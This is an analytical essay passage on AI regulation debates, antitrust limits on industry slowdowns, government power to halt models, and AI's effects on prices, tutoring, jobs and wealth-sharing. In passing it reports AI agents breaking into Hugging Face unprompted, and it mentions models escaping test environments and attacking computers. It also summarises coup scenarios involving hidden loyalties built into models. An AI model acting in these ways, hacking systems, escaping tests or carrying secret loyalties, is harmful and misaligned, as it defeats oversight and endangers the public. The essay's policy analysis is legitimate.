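In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied an older idea about alcohol prohibition to AI regulation. In this account, "Baptists" sincerely want a ban, while "bootleggers" support it because they will profit from it. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups, in which their firm invests.

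Sacks's charge of regulatory capture now has support from several directions. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Lowe Doescher (2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, agrees that safety rules could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism carries extra weight because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from such a market. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

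Critics of regulation also stand to gain from their position. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, points out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, which Masnick considers the company most hostile to small competitors. Meta would also escape a slowdown if the campaign against regulation succeeded. These interests are a reason to check the critics' arguments, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

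### The bill that Anthropic drafted

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Safety advocates, who had often been Anthropic's allies, were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. A federal law can have that effect if it overrides state laws and imposes weaker duties.

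*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published framework written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shown the draft to a few congressional offices. The draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answered that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and that a weak first draft sets a low starting point for negotiation.

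*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had promised changes by 20 October. Amodei's November essay went further, leaving states free to set stricter rules in most areas. On 7 December he acknowledged mistakes in the process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read the text and thought his team had gone beyond its task. Cimino's more flattering account had presented the draft as a faithful translation of company policy.

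The episode is poor evidence for Sacks's version of regulatory capture and better evidence for Hashim's. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules too heavy for small rivals to bear, while Hashim complains that the rules were too light to restrain Anthropic. A law could do both, by demanding expensive paperwork from everyone while leaving large developers free to release what they like, but the backlash was about weakness. The episode also shows how easily a company can get its own wording in front of legislators, and that publicity can make it retreat within days.

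### When companies opposed the rules they are said to want

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which is evidence against the claim that frontier developers want heavy regulation to protect their market. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few companies could afford, and would have made their developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

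The year before, Altman had told the US Senate that he favoured licences for powerful AI. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. This record fits the suspicion that companies like regulation in general but dislike particular laws that would burden them, rather than the claim that OpenAI wants every rule it can get. Leaders at Microsoft also joined the 30 November appeal for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The companies' reaction to an actual bill will be more informative than the appeal was.

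Size thresholds deal with much of the fixed-cost problem. In the example above, a company at the $500 million line would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance, and a startup would spend nothing. But Frazier reports that startups say these exemptions don't spare them extra work. Large customers might, for instance, demand the same safety documents from every supplier. He recommends judging a law by what small companies actually experience, and including a *sunset clause*, which makes the law expire unless legislators renew it.

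Independent assessors can also make regulatory capture harder, if the companies don't choose them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own embedded evaluators and negotiate the terms of access. Lawmakers could instead charge developers a fee and have a public body assign the evaluators.

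### When rivals agree to slow down

Frontier developers could try to bypass government and agree among themselves to move more slowly. OpenAI has said it would work with other frontier developers on safety "with or without government support", in the words of ABC News. But an agreement between developers to slow down could be illegal.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts normally condemn deals between rivals to limit output, whatever their motive. A national society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, ruling that arguments that competition itself is harmful should be made to Congress. An AI company that justified a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same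 argument.

Antitrust law is strict partly because agreements between competitors to go slowly can hurt the public. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case that year. If an agreement to slow AI development stopped the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices for six months, customers would then pay about 3.6 times as much as they would have without it.

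The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts this objection bluntly, demanding that the companies stop asking for antitrust law to make way "so you can form a cartel". Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported that Sacks dared the companies to slow down without Washington. A company that did so alone would avoid the legal problem, because it would need no agreement with its competitors, but in Gan's model this would achieve much less than a common rule.

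The companies have lawful ways to coordinate. They may jointly ask Congress for a law, and obeying a law that binds everyone requires no agreement between them. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI that covered safety tests and the timing of training runs, excluded prices and customers, and required a government official to attend their meetings. A public rule is still safer than a private agreement, because outsiders can see its terms and challenge them.

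### The power to stop AI

Andreessen objects to more than regulatory capture. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he calls deaths that faster AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He regards AI as a tool with no aims of its own, so he sees more danger in whoever controls it than in the technology. A government that can decide who builds AI could restrict development to a few obedient companies. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him they intended something like this and had advised him not to fund AI startups. He would let large companies, startups and open-source developers compete freely so that no government or company could dominate, and he would use AI to defend against misuse.

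Masnick offers a less principled explanation of Andreessen and Horowitz's politics. He notes that when they explained their support for Trump in 2024, they complained at length that President Biden and some agency heads would not meet them, although they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. Andreessen's technical claim looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Competition between developers can prevent one of them from dominating, but it does not remove the hazard externality.

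People who think AI is dangerous can still object to regulating it on civil-liberties grounds. An official who can block a model for being dangerous can threaten to block it for other reasons, such as what it tells users about the president. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, for example, officials would have had a far more powerful threat than the loss of government contracts if they had also been able to stop the company from training its next model. Evaluators with access to a company's records might also see customers' private conversations.

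In the 1990s the US government used a similar licensing system for software. It treated encryption programs as weapons and required a licence to publish them where foreigners could obtain them. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the system violated freedom of speech, partly because officials had too much discretion and courts could not review their decisions promptly. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Judges have not settled whether an AI model deserves the same protection as a program's source code.

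Supporters of regulation can answer that the government already has many of these powers. It penalised Anthropic without an AI statute, and it has kept its rules for voluntary testing private. A law with public criteria and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the current system does.

Such a law could divide the power to halt AI. Outside evaluators would determine what a model can do, a civilian agency would decide whether it had crossed a threshold, and a court would review the decision. The thresholds would cover specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an escape from a test environment, but not a model's opinions. Evaluators would need a separate warrant to read customers' conversations.

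These protections take time, which matters when a model is already attacking other computers. American courts handle a similar problem with temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI agency could likewise halt a model at once and then have two weeks to convince a judge. This would not prevent every abuse, since two weeks can matter in a close race and a government may defy its courts, but it would make a safety power hard to use quietly for years.

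### Which objections could a better law meet?

Some critics would reject any binding rule on AI development. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and he holds developers responsible for making their products safe. Revenue thresholds or assigned evaluators would not change his mind, because he does not think the danger justifies a new law. Critics who warn that China would take the lead can object to any American rule that slows development, however well Congress drafts it. To answer these critics, supporters of regulation need evidence about the danger and about China.

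Noah and Frazier object to particular designs of regulation. Noah wants the government to regulate without letting the companies write the rules, and Frazier accepts intervention where companies lack a business reason to disclose what regulators need to know. Lawmakers can satisfy such critics by exempting small companies, publishing drafts, leaving state laws in place and setting an expiry date for the rules. Safety advocates were also angry about the design of the October draft, and a stronger bill would satisfy them.

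Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have reason to worry about losing useful products and about government abuse. Any rule that slows AI will delay something valuable, and any enforceable rule gives officials some power. Better drafting can reduce both problems but not eliminate them, so stricter rules need more evidence of danger to justify them, and a power to stop training needs much more than a disclosure law does.

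## Whether faster growth benefits most people

Delaying AI harms most people only if the gains would have reached them. Those gains can come through lower prices, free services, new medicines, higher wages, and tax-funded public spending. Each also depends on something that better AI does not supply, such as competition between sellers or a government willing to spend.

### Prices, free access and medicines

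AI itself is getting cheaper very quickly, but households spend most of their money on other things. A company that saves money by using AI will cut its prices only if rivals would otherwise take its customers. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France. They found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and that 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, the savings will go first to owners and perhaps to staff. They could be wrong, since a firm may not foresee that a competitor will undercut it.

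Many companies offer AI for free, which helps people who could never afford a consultant or a private teacher. It doesn't help the 2.2 billion people whom the International Telecommunication Union counted as offline in 2025. Companies also tend to reserve their best models for paying customers. As costs fall, they can offer those models for free within a couple of years, so delaying frontier models would also delay free access to them.

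Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity or dosage in place of some slow experiments. That could bring drugs to market sooner, but it would not make them affordable. Effective combination treatment for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year. Most Africans with the virus went without it until well after 2001, when the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the drugs for $350 a year and foreign donors began to pay for them.

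### Three trials of AI tutors

Tutoring is a good test of whether access is enough, because rich families already pay for tutors and AI could give one to everybody. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a study of 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Researchers asked teachers to use Google's AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was testing its own product, and with so few classrooms the size of the gain is uncertain (*p* = 0.029). *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that stronger students gained most. A tutor like this could therefore raise the average score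 while widening the gap between students.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, during daily remedial sessions and could ask its AI tutor for help. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as students gain from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all tried the tutor, but the typical student consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tool is ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way.

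*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. It compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

| Trial | Effect, in standard deviations | Where a student at the 50th percentile would end up |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, teacher-led, eight weeks | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
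| Tennessee, students ask for help themselves | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | 53rd percentile |
| US university, tutor built into the course | −0.37 | 36th percentile |

Having a teacher lead may be what makes AI tutors work, but the trials cannot isolate the teacher's effect because the students also differed in age, subject and country. The trials do show that giving people a capable tutor does not always help them. Schools could get more out of the AI tutors they already have by learning how to use them, even if frontier AI development slowed.

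### Productivity, wages and jobs

Higher productivity can create or destroy jobs. If AI lets each of a company's 100 employees produce 25% more, the company can make the same amount with 80. But if it lowers its prices and customers buy 50% more, it needs 120. France's finance ministry describes both effects in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) and considers the net result still uncertain. French firms' plans to keep prices unchanged are a bad sign for jobs, because lower prices are one of the main ways productivity creates demand.

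In an earlier study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI, although employment fell when they used it for administrative work. But these firms may have grown by taking customers from rivals that then shrank, so their growth doesn't show that the whole economy gained jobs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses payroll records that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, and employment grew by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

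Young people did much worse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89% of its old level instead of 110%), compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Base pay changed little, so exposed workers who kept their jobs do not seem to have received much of the productivity gain in their salaries.

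Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, disputed an earlier version of their research and attributed the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates after 2022. That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's exposure to interest rates.

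Hiring in France follows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations more exposed to AI. Among people aged 21 to 29, it fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The difference shrinks with age. But fewer employees also left their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms.

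Women may have more at stake than men. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that women hold 63% of the 4.5 million French jobs most exposed to AI, many of them in accounting and administration, but only 49.5% of all jobs. A job is exposed if AI can do or assist with many of its tasks, so exposure does not show that these women will lose their jobs.

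Canada is the main counterexample. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs that AI could most easily take over. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. However, the Bank of Canada estimates that the risk of unemployment has risen in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because workers who lose their jobs there now have more trouble finding another.

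AI has not caused a large fall in total employment in any of the three countries. The American and French data suggest that the harm so far falls on people trying to start a career, who are not included in counts of layoffs. All of this evidence concerns AI that still needs a lot of human help, so it is a weak guide to the effects of the far stronger systems that the AI Futures Project expects within a few years. Amodei fears that such systems could leave the economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", where sharing the wealth is much harder than creating it.

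### If states and companies no longer need people

Work gives people influence as well as income. A government that depends on its people's taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and an employer has to offer terms that workers will accept. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove these reasons. Their arguments share most of their steps:

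1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, including management and government administration.
2. Employers that keep using people lose to competitors that don't, so even reluctant ones switch.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies.
4. Strikes and refusals to cooperate lose their force, because nobody needs the people who are refusing.
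5. Governments and companies put less into schools, health and rights, and people have too little money and influence left to reverse the change.

Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which a government living on oil revenue can neglect its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the outcome could occur without anyone intending it, even if the AI does exactly what its owners ask. They also expect the trends to reinforce each other. For example, companies made rich by AI could lobby against laws that would protect people's incomes.

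A good objection is that citizens don't earn their votes by working. Retired people produce little for the market, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions. Elections can therefore protect people without economic power, although pensioners live among workers whose taxes pay for those pensions. The resource curse is also disputed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, and *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. If this is right, strong institutions could survive the change. However, the comparison may understate the risk from AI, because an oil state still needs people as teachers, police and soldiers.

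The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all valuable human work, and the job figures so far show nothing close to that. The early stages of such a change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic change, which makes it difficult to know when to act.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a faster, deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of people to cooperate. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated soldiers and officials might not refuse such orders. A head of state could commission AI systems openly loyal to him alone, or a developer could build a secret loyalty into models that the government later adopts. A small group might also keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

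Proposed safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Amodei would put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures and ban their use inside the country. He would also give anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's.

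Rapid growth makes it more likely that one group will get far ahead, because a lead of a few months becomes a large difference in capability. Rival institutions with their own AI would then offer much less protection against a coup, although sceptics can point out that armies adopt equipment slowly. Slowing down can also concentrate power if governments do it by putting all advanced AI into one national project. The AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit avoids this problem because the public would get new models first.

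### Ways to share the gains

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause* in 2020, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If the promise covered half of all profit above 1% of the world's yearly output, or about $1.2 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe $400 billion, half of the $800 billion above the threshold. That would be $49 for each person on Earth, or $500 each if it went only to the poorest 800 million. For them, $500 is nearly half a year's income at the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. Today's companies would owe nothing. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue were profit, that revenue would have to grow 18-fold to reach the threshold.

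The clause might also make the race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster, up to a maximum of 1, is

*lead* / (*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)).

Here *lead* is the winner's advantage over the runner-up, and *e* is how bad it is to lose to a rival, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. The share of profit pledged is *τ*, and *d* is the fraction by which companies value a donated dollar less than one they keep. With a lead of 0.3, an *e* of 1 and no clause, the chance of avoiding disaster is 30%. If companies pledge half their profits to causes they value at 80 cents on the dollar (so *d* is 0.2), it rises to 54%. If they pledge three-quarters, the winner takes every precaution. Companies take fewer risks to avoid losing because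 a loss is less bad for them when they value what the winner's profits will fund.

The clause's effect on safety therefore depends on how much companies value the donations. If they value them at nothing, *d* is 1, the terms cancel, and the clause makes no difference to safety. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company gives up money alone. They acknowledge that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might be powerful enough to avoid paying it. OpenAI's history suggests that companies can abandon such promises long before they owe anything. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, before anyone had come close to reaching it, and gave the nonprofit a large shareholding instead.

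Taxes do not depend on a company's goodwill, but American taxes fall mainly on work. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated an effective rate of over 25% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment. At those rates, every $100 billion that moves from wages to software costs the government about $20 billion, just when more people may need help. Amodei suggests raising taxes on capital gains or on the companies that benefit, and using the money for a basic income if job losses prove large and lasting. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, which is 48 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. AI companies could not fund that unless the economy had already grown enormously.

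A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of the profits through ownership. Norway's oil fund holds roughly $350,000 per inhabitant, and Alaska's has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, so it could in principle do the same with AI companies. A 10% stake in Anthropic at its offering price would be worth $150 billion, or about $440 per American. If the fund paid out 3% a year, each person would get $13. To replace anyone's wages, the fund would have to own much more than one company and buy early.

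Wage insurance is cheaper because it goes only to people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The United States used to offer it to workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that the program got people back to work sooner and paid for itself. Wage insurance would help less with the problem in the American and French data, because people who have never been hired have no old wage to insure. Subsidies for hiring and training beginners would suit them better.

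Public compute gives researchers and small organisations access to chips they could not afford. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 advanced chips, which is enough for universities to study AI but too few to compete with frontier developers. The largest private sites have hundreds of thousands.

| Proposal | What already exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Personal pledges, such as the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth | A binding clause signed by all frontier developers |
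| Taxes on AI income | Ordinary taxes on profits and capital gains | Higher rates or a special tax to fund a basic income |
| Public wealth fund | Funds in Norway and Alaska, paid for by oil | A large national fund that owns AI companies |
| Wage support | Training grants; American wage insurance, which stopped taking new cases in 2022 | Wage insurance and retention incentives for workers affected by AI |
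| Public compute | Isambard-AI; a US pilot for researchers that began in 2024 | CalCompute, a public cluster that California's SB 53 sets out to plan |

None of these measures requires slower AI development, and the largest ones need AI to make the economy much richer first. But slower growth would give legislators time to pass them while workers still have bargaining power. People who favor putting growth first have a reason to support such laws early, because keeping a promise to share the gains later would depend on whoever holds the money by then.

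### What the public says about the pace

Most Americans choose safety over speed when asked about the trade-off. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules. A survey later that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that 5% of Americans supported fast, unregulated development.

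In the United States, AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of experts, but 17% of the public, thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among the public, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts. In France, DG Trésor cites a survey in which 62% of respondents thought AI put jobs at risk.

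*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic staff with those of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Many people who tell pollsters that AI should slow down may therefore be picturing much slower progress than its developers expect. Learning what the developers expect might make them more cautious or more eager for the cures AI could bring.

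Most of these surveys asked only Americans, although the pace set in California affects everyone. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Those answers do not show that Indonesians would accept a greater risk of catastrophe to get such products, a question hardly anybody has asked them.
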